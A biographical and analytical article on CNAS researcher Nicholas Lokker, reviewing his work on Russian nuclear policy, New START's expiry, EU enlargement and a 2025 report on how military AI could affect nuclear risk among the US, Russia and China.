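# Nicholas Lokker: CNAS researcher on Russia, nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence

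## Education, posts and coauthors

Nicholas Lokker is a foreign policy analyst who writes about Russia, the European Union and relations between Europe and the United States. He has done most of his published work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on national security and defense policy. He began writing about nuclear weapons with *Assessing the Evolving Russian Nuclear Threat* (2023), a joint CNAS study of how Moscow's nuclear threats and forces had changed since it invaded Ukraine. He took up artificial intelligence in a second joint CNAS report, *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), on how military AI could affect nuclear risk among the United States, China and Russia.

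### CNAS and its programs

CNAS groups its researchers into regional and subject programs. Lokker works in Transatlantic Security, which covers Europe and Russia. The other regional programs include Indo-Pacific Security and Middle East Security, and the subject programs include defense, energy and economics, and technology. Most of the center's AI specialists work in the technology program. According to CNAS's *Technology & National Security* page, that program aims to help US and allied policymakers compete with China in AI, biotechnology, digital infrastructure and quantum information science. CNAS also runs a project solely on AI, which, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* page, advises government on the most critical questions of AI policy.

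Researchers from different CNAS programs write together, and the center files their work under each relevant program. CNAS (2025) says that it takes no institutional positions on policy and that a publication reflects only its authors' views. It also says that it does no lobbying and lists its donors every year. Some of its money comes from the US government, which it advises. For example, the US military's European Command, through an office called the Russia Strategic Initiative, paid for a September 2025 report by Kendall-Taylor, Townsend and colleagues (2025).

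Lokker has held two kinds of post at CNAS. A research associate is a staff researcher who ranks below the fellows and senior fellows and does both joint and individual work. The center's biography page, CNAS's *Nicholas Lokker*, lists examples of both from early 2024. He wrote alone about congressional aid to Ukraine and about the legacy of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. He and Jason Moyer urged Congress to commit to better relations with the EU. He also compiled figures on sanctions against Russian energy with three other researchers, and contributed to a collective comment on the second anniversary of the full-scale war in Ukraine, alongside the head of CNAS, Richard Fontaine.

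Adjunct fellows are less closely tied to CNAS. They have a CNAS title and can publish through the center, but many have their main jobs elsewhere. In the technology program, for instance, one adjunct is head of global affairs at the AI company Anthropic and another is an associate vice chancellor at the University of Tennessee.

### From Duke to Washington

Lokker earned a BA in political science and Romance languages at Duke University and spent a year teaching English in Clermont-Ferrand, France. He interned in the European Parliament's research service, which prepares briefings for the Parliament's members. In the summer of 2020, he interned at the American Institute for Contemporary German Studies (AICGS), a Washington institute that studies Germany and its relations with the United States. He helped its president and fellows with research and wrote for its website.

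AICGS's *Nick Lokker* collects his early articles on a range of European subjects. One is about Germany's motto for its EU Council presidency and whether it was a dig at Donald Trump. Two others are about Berlin's airport, which was about to open after decades of mishaps, and Munich's, which he said American airports could learn from. *Changing German Views Point to a Brighter Future for EU Foreign Policy* (Lokker, 2020) is the closest to his later work. It starts from the complaint that the EU is an economic and regulatory superpower but has little influence in a crisis.

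He then took a master's degree in German and European studies at Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, in the class of 2022. In his Georgetown student profile, *Nicholas Lokker*, he gave his intended focus as transatlantic and European regional security and EU-Russia relations, and said he was preparing for a career in foreign policy. While still a student he wrote about Germany again, this time with a classmate. *The Other German Elections* (Walter and Lokker, 2021) covers the votes overshadowed by the contest to succeed Angela Merkel. His student biography also lists internships at the Center for European Policy Analysis, another Washington think tank, and in the CNAS Transatlantic Security Program, whose staff he later joined. He speaks French and Spanish, and some German and Russian.

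Neither of his degrees is technical, and as a student he did not list nuclear weapons or AI among his interests. He seems to have come to both subjects through his work on Russia.

CNAS had published the Russia report with his name on it by October 2023. The following April, Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA), a Pentagon-sponsored research program, introduced him as a CNAS research associate in *Assessing the Evolving Russian Nuclear Threat* (2024), its summary of a talk on that report. He had the same title in June 2025, when he argued for EU enlargement on The Loop, a political science blog. The Loop's author page, *Articles by Nicholas Lokker*, lists his subjects as Russian foreign and security policy, transatlantic policy toward Russia, European integration and international security institutions. It adds The Washington Quarterly, a policy journal, to the outlets CNAS lists for him,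 which include Foreign Policy, Politico Europe, War on the Rocks and Lawfare.

Lokker's title at CNAS has since changed. In November 2025, CNAS still listed him as a research associate on its page for the 2025 report. By November 2026 it listed him as an adjunct fellow in the same program, with a focus on relations among the United States, Europe and Russia. Other public sources do little to narrow down when in those twelve months the change happened. His CNAS biography still had the old title in April 2026, but its list of publications stops in the spring of 2024, so it was probably out of date. *Nicholas Lokker*, his author page at the European Leadership Network, a group of European security specialists, described him in November 2026 only as a researcher at CNAS. Adjunct fellows usually have a main job elsewhere, so he may well have one by now, but he does not appear to have announced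 it.

Lokker has only a slight connection to the center's technology program, through the 2025 report, which CNAS filed under its Indo-Pacific Security, Transatlantic Security, and Technology and National Security programs. The technology program's staff page in late 2026 lists more than thirty people, including adjuncts and an intern, but not Lokker or his three coauthors. The report's intended readers help explain why people from outside the technology program wrote it. Lokker and his coauthors meant it for foreign policy and national security generalists, and set out to bring together what specialists on AI, nuclear forces and the three countries had worked out separately.

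### The coauthors

Andrea Kendall-Taylor, who directs the Transatlantic Security Program, is the only person who coauthored both nuclear reports with Lokker. She spent a decade in the US intelligence community. Between 2015 and 2018 she worked at the National Intelligence Council, which prepares the intelligence agencies' joint assessments, as deputy national intelligence officer for Russia and Eurasia. She studies Russia, authoritarian government and the state of the transatlantic alliance.

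Michael Kofman, a specialist on the Russian military, was the second author on the 2023 report. He was then a senior research scientist at the Center for Naval Analyses and held an adjunct post at CNAS. By April 2024 he had moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The fourth author was Heli Hautala, an adjunct senior fellow from the Finnish foreign service who works on Russia and on security in Northern Europe. All four authors study Russia or the region around it.

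The 2025 team was more mixed. Jacob Stokes, the first author, is deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program and works on US relations with China. In 2023 he published a CNAS report with Alexander Sullivan and Noah Greene on how Washington could manage the strategic risks of competing with Beijing in military AI. The 2025 report continues the same series, which also includes a 2024 study by Samuel Bendett of AI in Russia's confrontation with the West. Colin Kahl, the second author, was undersecretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration and is now at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Kendall-Taylor and Lokker, the third and fourth authors, were the two from the Transatlantic program.

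### Who wrote what

CNAS does not say on either report's page who drafted which part, so readers cannot tell how much Lokker wrote. A reasonable guess is that Stokes supplied the material on China and AI, Kahl the Pentagon's view of policy, and the other two the material on Russia. All four share responsibility for the argument because they put their names to it, and all the more because CNAS takes no positions of its own.

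The order of names gives a little evidence of how much Lokker contributed to each report. Neither list is alphabetical, so someone chose the order. In 2023 Lokker, a research associate, was listed third, ahead of Hautala, who outranked him as an adjunct senior fellow. This suggests that rank alone didn't decide the order, and hints that he did a substantial share of the work. In 2025 he was listed last, behind three senior people, either because he did the least or because he was the most junior, even if he did a great deal.

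The Russia report's four authors were all listed as speakers for the SMA talk, but in its summary SMA called the report Lokker's "latest article co-authored for CNAS" and attributed the main points to him by name, including the view that Russian leaders deliberately keep their conditions for nuclear use vague. This means at least that he could present the argument to a defense audience and that the organizers associated it with him. It is weaker evidence about who first had the ideas, because whoever writes up a session with four speakers may credit everything to the one who talked most.

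Nothing comparable exists for the AI report, and its launch is weak evidence in the other direction. In a press release, CNAS's *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), the center credited the findings to all four authors and said that "the authors" had discussed them on its podcast, Brussels Sprouts. But on the episode's own page, CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon with Colin Kahl and Jacob Stokes* (2025), the center listed only Kahl and Stokes as guests, with Kendall-Taylor and her usual cohost, Jim Townsend, as hosts, and did not name Lokker. So the three senior authors presented the report to the public. Think tanks commonly put forward the first author and the former official, whoever did the drafting, so Lokker's absence says little about his share of the work.

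Lokker's solo work is a better guide to his own opinions. The European Leadership Network has published two commentaries he wrote alone, one on Russia's retreat from arms control and one on European integration since the invasion. They confirm that he has his own views on Russian policy, including nuclear policy. They don't show his views on military AI, where the arguments are best credited to the four authors jointly.

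### Four nuclear terms

Lokker's nuclear work uses terms from the Cold War. *Deterrence* means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that its costs would exceed its gains. Between nuclear powers, it depends on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government that doubts its weapons would survive has a reason to fire them early in a crisis, and a rival that suspects this has a reason to fire even earlier. *Strategic stability* is the condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, from the London defense institute RUSI, describes a current strain on that stability. In its account, Moscow perceives a growing American ability to destroy its nuclear forces with a combination of conventional and nuclear weapons, and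 this threat gives it a strong incentive to use its own nuclear weapons more heavily.

*Non-strategic nuclear weapons* are shorter-range weapons meant for a regional war. They were never covered by the limits Washington and Moscow agreed for their strategic arsenals, the long-range weapons that can reach each other's homeland. New START, the last treaty to set those limits, lapsed in February 2026. In Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, Feb. 2–9, 2026* (2026), analysts were already debating the consequences for arms control.

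## Lokker's writing on Russia, nuclear weapons and Europe

In *Assessing the Evolving Russian Nuclear Threat* (October 2023), Lokker and his three coauthors examined how Russia's losses in Ukraine would affect its nuclear policy. They concluded that Moscow would depend more on nuclear weapons as its army grew weaker, and that it would probably see a need to use them earlier in a future war with NATO.

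Lokker himself holds the report's main argument, whoever drafted it. He had made much of the same case under his own name three months earlier, in a set of staff comments that CNAS (2023) published to mark the release of the film *Oppenheimer*. He wrote that Russia was trying to offset the damage to its conventional forces with nuclear coercion, and warned of "a shortened pathway to nuclear war".

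### The argument of the 2023 report

The authors didn't think Russian nuclear threats were new. Putin made several after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and Russia held two strategic nuclear exercises instead of the usual one a year. Putin publicly asked for a higher alert level at the start of the 2022 invasion, but no evidence emerged that the forces had changed their posture. Western analysts expected most of this from Moscow in a war.

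The authors thought Russia's nuclear rhetoric had become "more permissive, more inconsistent, and more instrumental". In September 2022, for example, according to The Cipher Brief, Putin promised to use "all the means at our disposal" to defend Russian territory and added that this was "not a bluff". At other times Russian leaders played down the idea of striking first. According to SMA's summary of the April 2024 talk, Lokker saw four aims behind the threats: to keep the West out of the war, to make Ukraine comply with Russian demands, to look like a great power abroad and to look strong at home. He also stressed the large gap between what Russia said and what it did.

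The authors expected Russia's actions to catch up, mainly because of the state of its army. By August 2023 the open-source tracker Oryx had counted 11,638 pieces of lost Russian equipment, including 2,218 tanks. Russia had also used much of its stock of long-range precision weapons, and the authors thought sanctions would slow its rebuilding for five to ten years. Nuclear weapons are a relatively cheap substitute. The report quotes the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, who wrote in a military journal in 2023 that they protect the country with "a much smaller amount of allocations for defense". NATO was also expanding to include Finland and Sweden, and Putin had reasons to feel less secure in office. The authors therefore predicted a more assertive nuclear posture, especially in non-strategic weapons, but warned that it was too soon for firm conclusions.

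They described two ways in which a war with NATO could turn nuclear early. Russia might use nuclear weapons on the battlefield to beat stronger conventional forces, or it might use them to stave off defeat. In both cases, its army's weakness would leave it fewer steps to take before using nuclear weapons. They thought this could happen without either side planning it, because since 2022 Washington and Moscow had each found it harder to tell where the other's red lines lay and could cross one unknowingly.

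Other researchers disagreed about the red lines at the time. The Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia (FPRI 2023) found that both sides appeared to understand them and that the greatest risk of escalation had probably passed, although a sudden collapse of Russian forces could revive it. Events since then fit this view somewhat better. In November 2024, Washington approved Ukrainian strikes inside Russia with American ATACMS missiles, and Moscow responded with a new nuclear doctrine and a conventional missile strike. Neither side used nuclear weapons, but this doesn't prove that either knew what would trigger their use.

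The report's weakest argument is probably the one about public opinion. It says that nuclear talk at home "could" change what Russians find acceptable and so remove a possible restraint on the Kremlin. The CNAS press release made a stronger claim, referring to shifts in public perceptions. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco later tested the idea in a survey experiment with a representative sample of Russians. According to the Peace Research Center Prague, they found that support for using nuclear weapons against NATO countries had stayed stable after the invasion. The Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* reports from the same research that about 71 percent opposed a nuclear strike on a military target in Ukraine. A poll by the independent Levada Center, cited by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), found less opposition, with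 56 percent calling nuclear use in Ukraine unjustifiable and 29 percent calling it justified. These results suggest that public opposition remained, though it is unclear how much that restrains an autocracy.

### What Russia has done since

The clearest match with the authors' expectations is the nuclear doctrine that Russia published in November 2024. The previous version, as CSIS's *Deter and Divide* lists its terms, allowed for nuclear use in four situations:

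- reliable data showed ballistic missiles on their way to Russia or its allies;
- an enemy used nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against them;
- an enemy attacked Russia's nuclear command system;
- a conventional attack threatened "the very existence" of the Russian state.

The new doctrine loosened the condition for a nuclear response to conventional attacks. The Hudson Institute quotes it as covering a conventional conflict that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Moscow decides what counts as critical. Because Russia had annexed four Ukrainian regions in 2022 without fully controlling them, a Ukrainian advance inside Ukraine could meet the condition as written.

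Russia's physical steps are better evidence of its nuclear posture than its published doctrine, since the Kremlin could use nuclear weapons first whatever the doctrine says, as CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes. In late November 2024, Russia fired an intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Ifri (2025), a French institute of international relations, treats that launch as the peak of an effort, begun in 2023, to make Russia's threats credible again by backing them with concrete measures. Russia had announced before the CNAS report came out that it would station non-strategic weapons in Belarus, and by May 2026 a storage site there appeared to be nearly finished, according to *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The forecast of a more assertive posture has therefore held up well.

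Moscow's threats also look less erratic in hindsight. CSIS's *The Long Shadow*, which drew on a study of nearly 450 statements and other signals, concluded that Russian officials stepped up their threats after battlefield setbacks and at times responded to outside pressure. This fits Lokker's view that Moscow was deliberately ambiguous.

The forecast about early nuclear use is untested, since Russia and NATO have not gone to war. Ifri thought the chance of a limited, demonstrative strike in Ukraine was already very slim and that Trump's Russia policy made it slimmer. RUSI disputes the reasoning behind the forecast. It attributes the change in Russian strategy to two trends that predate the war: the American threat to Russia's nuclear forces, and better air and missile defense in Europe, which could disrupt Russian plans for small, measured nuclear strikes in a regional war. If RUSI is right,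 rebuilding the Russian army would not solve the problem, and a large strike would be a greater danger than a small early one.

### Arms control as collateral damage

Lokker and his coauthors had also predicted fewer opportunities for arms control. He wrote about this alone in January 2025, in the European Leadership Network commentary *In Russia's perceived war with the West, arms control is collateral damage*. His main example was New START.

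That treaty took effect on February 5, 2011. It let each side deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Neither side could own more than 800 launchers, deployed or not, so neither could keep a large reserve for a quick expansion. The two governments also exchanged data and inspected each other's sites. The treaty ran for ten years and allowed one five-year extension, which Biden and Putin agreed to in 2021. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never restarted, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

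In Lokker's account, Moscow then ended its cooperation under the treaty in stages. In the summer of 2022 it refused inspections. That November it called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation. It later rejected an American offer of talks without preconditions.

He gives two reasons. Russia sees existing agreements as part of a Western-dominated order that it wants to overturn, and it refuses to talk so that Western governments will feel pressure and see the collapse of arms control as a consequence of helping Ukraine. These reasons are in tension, which he doesn't really address. A government that wants to destroy the old order has no use for its treaties, but one that withholds arms control as a bargaining chip should be willing to resume it in exchange for concessions.

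Lokker thought that money troubles, pressure from China or India, or a successor to Putin could bring Russia back to arms control negotiations. Washington judged that Russia was probably still within New START's numerical limits, and Moscow still gave notice of its missile launches, including the one at Dnipro. He advised the West to prepare in the meantime for a world without arms control and to rely on verification that doesn't need Moscow's active help. He also warned Trump against a bad deal.

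In September 2025, Putin offered to keep informally to New START's central limits for one year. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Trump said he wanted a better treaty. His officials wanted it to cover Russia's non-strategic weapons and deal with China's growing arsenal, but China refused to take part. Six days after the treaty expired, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

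For the first time since 1972, no treaty capped American and Russian strategic weapons. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could double the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles and realistically add 400 to 500 to its submarines. In the extreme case, both arsenals could nearly double, but the federation thinks that is highly unlikely.

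These events support Lokker's claim that Moscow ties arms control to its wider quarrel with the West. Two days before the treaty expired, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that talks on strategic stability would require "far-reaching shifts" in the whole American approach to Russia. But the events fit poorly with the idea that Russia simply wants to dismantle the old agreements, because Moscow offered to keep the limits and Washington let the offer lapse.

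Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces at the UN's disarmament research institute in Geneva, reads Russian motives differently. He told Michigan Public (2026) that Russia is short of cash because of the war and not very interested in a bigger arsenal. He thinks it wants Washington to treat it as an equal, and that its nuclear weapons are one way to claim that status. A treaty with equal limits would serve this aim well. Podvig's reading explains the 2025 offer better than Lokker's first reason does, though the offer also required little of Moscow. It involved no verification and didn't limit non-strategic weapons, in which Russia has a large lead. In their 2023 report, Lokker and his coauthors had warned that Russia might feign interest in arms control to test NATO's unity, but both a Russian refusal and a Russian offer can seem to confirm that warning.

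In *Under the gun*, an older and more hopeful paper, the European Council on Foreign Relations argued that Russia accepts agreements that lock in its military advantages, so Europe could bring it to negotiate by rearming and taking those advantages away. Europe is now rearming, but talks have not followed. In September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman called them "long overdue", according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). Commenting on the outcome of a November meeting between the Russian, Chinese and American leaders, Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect the dialogue to resume, as RIA Novosti (2026) and Lenta.ru (2026) reported. For now, Lokker's advice to plan for a long gap looks sound.

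### The case for EU enlargement

Lokker's work on Europe also starts from Russia. In January 2025, he and Kate Johnston argued in *Russia Wants a New World Order* that Moscow undermines the cohesion and enlargement of the EU and NATO partly to raise its own standing as a great power. *A US Strategy for Advancing EU Enlargement*, which he published in the Washington Quarterly that spring, argues that a larger EU would serve American interests and that Washington should use every tool it has to bring one about. He made a shorter version of the case in June, in *Why EU enlargement is a strategic necessity for the United States*.

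He argues that enlargement would make Europe safer, richer and more useful to Washington. Countries must reform before they join, and he points out that seven of the eight post-communist states that joined in 2004 had improved their Freedom House scores for political rights or civil liberties in the previous decade. Growth in new member states would create markets for American companies. Stability in Eastern Europe and the Western Balkans would also let Washington shift some of its troops and attention to Asia. He clearly meant this last point for the Trump administration.

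Much of the article lists steps the United States could take. Washington could insure private investors in Ukraine against political risk, appoint an envoy to win wider recognition for Kosovo, help Moldova with air defense, and threaten sanctions on officials who block their countries' path to membership. Lokker admits that Trump may never take much interest, but suggests that lower-level officials could do much of the work.

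The strongest objection is that enlargement could add to America's burden. *EU Enlargement*, published by SIEPS, a Swedish institute for European policy, favors enlargement but acknowledges that the EU would be admitting countries under direct Russian threat while its own security still depends on the United States and NATO. EU members have promised to help any member that comes under attack. Lokker says this promise would make the Kremlin more hesitant to attack Ukraine once Ukraine had joined, but that Ukraine can't join during the war because the promise would probably oblige the other members to fight. If they are unwilling to fight now, Moscow may doubt that they would fight later. If they did fight, the United States could be drawn into the war it had hoped to leave to Europeans, because most of them are NATO allies. This is more worrying because the 2023 report predicted that Russia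 would turn to nuclear weapons early against a stronger conventional enemy.

Lokker proposes securing the peace first, perhaps with European troops in Ukraine as a tripwire, meaning that Russia could not attack them without bringing in the countries that sent them. He concedes that nobody had settled where the troops would go, how many there would be or what they could do. Washington would therefore have to help solve this difficult problem before it saw any of the savings.

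Timing is also a problem, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) objects that geopolitics moves fast while enlargement is "slow and eminently stoppable". Lokker wants Washington to act while it has the opportunity, but he opposes any fast track to membership because Hungary joined with a flawed democracy and the EU has struggled to discipline it since. By June 2025 he acknowledged that momentum had slowed.

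Lokker was one of five contributors to *What America's Adversaries and Allies Hope to Gain at the U.N. General Assembly*, an expert roundup that War on the Rocks published in September 2026.

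## The 2025 report on how AI could change nuclear risk

In *Averting AI Armageddon* (February 2025), Lokker and his three coauthors widened the subject from Russia's nuclear policy to the rivalry among the United States, Russia and China. China was building up its arsenal, the nuclear order long led by Washington and Moscow was becoming less stable, and armed forces were finding more uses for AI. The report uses the term *AI-nuclear nexus* for the points at which military AI and nuclear weapons affect each other.

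Their main claim is that the danger varies from one use of AI to another. In the report's summary on the CNAS website, they say it depends on what role humans keep, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI helps the attacker more than the defender.

They look for these dangers in three areas: nuclear command systems, the nuclear balance, and conventional forces whose use could threaten nuclear ones. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute later used almost the same division in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. They cite the CNAS report, so their choice is not fully independent support for it.

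### Four military uses of AI

The report lists four kinds of military AI: classification models, analytic and predictive models, generative AI, and autonomy.

A classification model sorts things into categories. For example, it might label each vehicle in a satellite picture as a missile launcher or an ordinary truck. Analytic and predictive models find patterns in large amounts of data and estimate what comes next, such as where a submarine is heading or when a missile part will wear out. Generative AI produces new text, images or sound, including draft briefings. Autonomy means a machine carries out a task without a person directing each step, as when a drone chooses its own route while searching an area. One weapon can combine several of these. A drone could use a classification model to recognize a launcher and a predictive model to guess where it will go next, then follow it autonomously.

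Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks generative AI is arguably a more immediate nuclear risk than people realize. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) pointed out that US agencies were already trying out language models. The models' output could end up in the assessments behind nuclear plans without anyone saying so. He considered the models of 2025 too unreliable for such work. Models have improved since then, but they still have very little real experience of nuclear decisions to learn from, because nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice.

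### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the systems that detect attacks, inform leaders and carry their orders. They include radars, satellites, aircraft, computers and radio links, and the people who run them. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to Shanahan.

AI could make these systems safer. Software that compares readings from many sensors could expose a false alarm or confirm a real attack sooner, which would give leaders more time to think. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, interviewed 32 experts for a study of emerging technology, and they often named better warning as a benefit. But Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* that developers would have to train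 the software on simulated attacks, because nobody has ever launched a large nuclear attack.

In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang imagine a warning system that uses an algorithm trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks. The algorithm may have picked up warning signs that mean little in reality. During a war, it could then mistake a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the start of an all-out attack. A leader who believed the warning might retaliate against an all-out attack that wasn't happening.

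Warning systems made such mistakes long before modern AI. Nazir and Imtiaz recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that in September 1983, a partly automated Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles with its highest level of confidence. Protocol required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report the attack at once, but he correctly judged it a false alarm.

Experts disagree about how much these systems already use AI. Klare and Liang wrote in November 2024 that the United States, Russia and China were installing AI-based analysis and decision support in them. Ten months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into NC3. They may disagree partly about what counts as "directly". According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon has made some progress using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack, but it is concentrating on planning, intelligence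 analysis and office work.

### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

The report's second area is the structure of the nuclear balance, which the CNAS press release describes in wider terms as "broader challenges to strategic stability". A central question is whether each side would keep its second-strike capability. Countries protect this capability by putting missiles on trucks and submarines because these are hard to find.

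Klare and Liang describe how AI could expose the trucks. Swarms of drones would watch the areas where the trucks operate. Algorithms would combine radar, satellite and electronic data and learn the crews' routines. A country that feared losing its launchers might then put more warheads on missiles that it could launch on warning, before the attack landed. In a crisis, its leaders would have only minutes to decide whether a warning was real.

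Klare and Liang think missile trucks will become vulnerable before submarines, because the sensors needed to track submarines across the oceans are still immature. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expressed more concern about submarines. According to Su and colleagues, it proposed truck-mounted missiles as a backup in case AI and better sensors exposed the American submarine fleet. Both could be right about the technology. A country with missiles on both trucks and submarines is safer than one that relies on either alone, even if both are becoming easier to find.

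An attacker would also need to find nearly all of its opponent's nuclear weapons. If an AI system had a 99 percent chance of locating each of 100 launchers, and its errors were unrelated, it would still probably miss at least one. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani asked listeners to imagine someone telling the president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Few presidents would attack on that assurance, because a single missed weapon could destroy a city.

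The country hiding its weapons may not find this reassuring, since it can't know how good its rival's system is. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about technology for tracking mobile launchers, which fits the Russian fears that RUSI described. Such fears could shorten decision times even if the tracking never worked well enough to use.

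Better tracking could also help arms control. Shanahan lists monitoring and verification among AI's stabilizing uses. Lokker calls for verification that does not require Moscow's active help, and software that counts launchers in satellite pictures, for example, could help with that.

### Entanglement

*Entanglement* is an overlap between conventional and nuclear forces or systems that lets a conventional fight threaten the nuclear ones. For example, the same command post may direct both kinds of forces, or the same satellite may carry messages for both.

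Klare and Liang describe how ordinary planning software could lead to a nuclear crisis. Early in a war between two nuclear powers, one side wants to weaken the other's conventional forces. Its staff would normally check each target for links to nuclear forces. If planners rely on AI trained on incomplete data, the software may recommend striking a command post without identifying that it also serves nuclear missiles. The other side could take a strike on the post as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces and feel pressure to use them while it can. Better software could reduce this risk by checking more options against a map of sensitive sites and warning planners away from those sites.

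The war between India and Pakistan in May 2025 came close to this situation. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which have AI-based guidance, and one strike targeted an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The case is good evidence that entanglement is dangerous but weaker evidence about AI, because Pakistan would have had to make the same judgment about a fast missile without AI guidance heading for the same base.

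In June 2025 Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with drones launched from nearby trucks, and reportedly hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Shaw and colleagues treat the attack as proof that nuclear forces are newly vulnerable to conventional attack. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so damage to nuclear forces doesn't automatically lead to nuclear war, at least when the damage is limited and the attacker has no nuclear weapons.

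### The role of humans

Governments have mostly responded to these dangers by promising to keep a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must approve an action before a machine carries it out. The safeguard works only if that person can tell when the machine is wrong.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too much, makes this harder. Shanahan expects it to be worst in a crisis, when time is short, information is ambiguous and people are under extreme stress. He is equally wary of people who trust gut instinct over the machine. Petrov was right to distrust the computer, but an officer who dismissed a true warning could lose the few minutes a country had to respond.

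The NTI study started from the concern that a human in the loop "may be a necessary but insufficient approach", because AI can corrupt the information that person relies on. Several of the experts interviewed for the study feared "good decisions based on bad information". An enemy could send a president a fake recording of a trusted adviser, or a language model could produce a briefing so polished that the president assumed the staff had already checked it.

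The experts also worried about people lower in the chain of command. Data from phones and apps could help an enemy identify missile crews and then harass, deceive or blackmail many of them at once. One expert imagined a campaign, prepared over years, that would cut a country's ability to retaliate by at least 10 percent. That figure is a guess, and the study reports a range of opinions without estimating how likely any of these attacks are. But it makes a strong case that human approval alone is a poor measure of safety. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, so an attacker would have to deceive only one person with the authority to decide.

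Lokker and his coauthors did not consider a human in the loop sufficient either. They wanted criteria for exactly how and when people should be involved in all nuclear-related processes, not only the launch decision.

### Single points of failure

A *single point of failure* is a component whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. Warning systems guard against one by checking sensors against each other. AI could weaken that protection even if every sensor stays in place.

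A simple calculation, which uses invented numbers and is not from the CNAS report, shows how. Suppose a warning system makes 1,000 readings a day and wrongly reports an attack in 1 of 100,000 readings. It will raise a false alarm about once every 100 days. Suppose a second sensor wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 of these false alarms. If the two sensors go wrong for unrelated reasons, they will both report a false attack only about once every 100,000 days, or 274 years.

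Next, suppose that one AI model interprets the data from both sensors. Some false alarms will come from a flaw in the model that also makes it misread the second sensor. If the flaw causes 1 false alarm in 100, the second sensor will wrongly confirm all of those, plus 1 in 1,000 of the rest. It will then confirm about 1.1 percent of false alarms instead of 0.1 percent, and the average wait for a confirmed false alarm will fall from 274 years to 25.

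| Share of false alarms that come from a flaw affecting both readings | Average time between false alarms that both sensors confirm |
|---|---|
| None | 274 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 137 years |
| 1 in 100 | 25 years |
| 1 in 10 | 2.7 years |
| All | 100 days |

Adding more sensors would hardly help if the same model interpreted them all. If a shared flaw caused 1 in 100 false alarms, a third sensor as good as the second would raise the wait from 25 years to only about 27.

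Shaw and colleagues suggest a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct models would vote on whether an attack was real. This would restore much of the protection if the models made different mistakes, but two models from different companies might still make the same ones if both were trained on the same simulated attacks. Requiring agreement also makes missing a real attack more likely. If each of two independent sensors misses 1 attack in 100, a system that needs both to agree will miss about 2 in 100. Su and colleagues say that governments' fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike could push them toward more automation.

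Shanahan worries most about a failure with no single cause. Small errors could pass from one system to the next and reinforce each other, including in conventional and intelligence systems that nobody thinks of as nuclear. For example, an image model might mislabel a convoy, and a language model might then repeat the mistake in a summary that a planner uses to raise the alert level. Each error would look minor, and an inspector looking for one critical component would miss the problem. The leaders at the end of the chain might not know that AI had been involved.

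Shanahan wants governments to trace AI's influence through all the systems that feed into nuclear decisions. This is probably the most important addition to the CNAS framework, though he concedes that no current simulation can capture all of these systems together in a real crisis.

### Offense and defense

The *offense-defense balance* describes whether a technology helps the attacker more than the defender. AI could help an attacker find hidden launchers, but it could also help a defender move launchers unpredictably or run convincing decoys, which would make a first strike less tempting.

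According to Shaw and colleagues, Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, expects deception to gain the advantage, as feeding false data into an enemy's systems becomes easier than detecting it. This could have mixed effects on nuclear risk, because decoys would protect a country's missiles but the same methods could fool its warning system.

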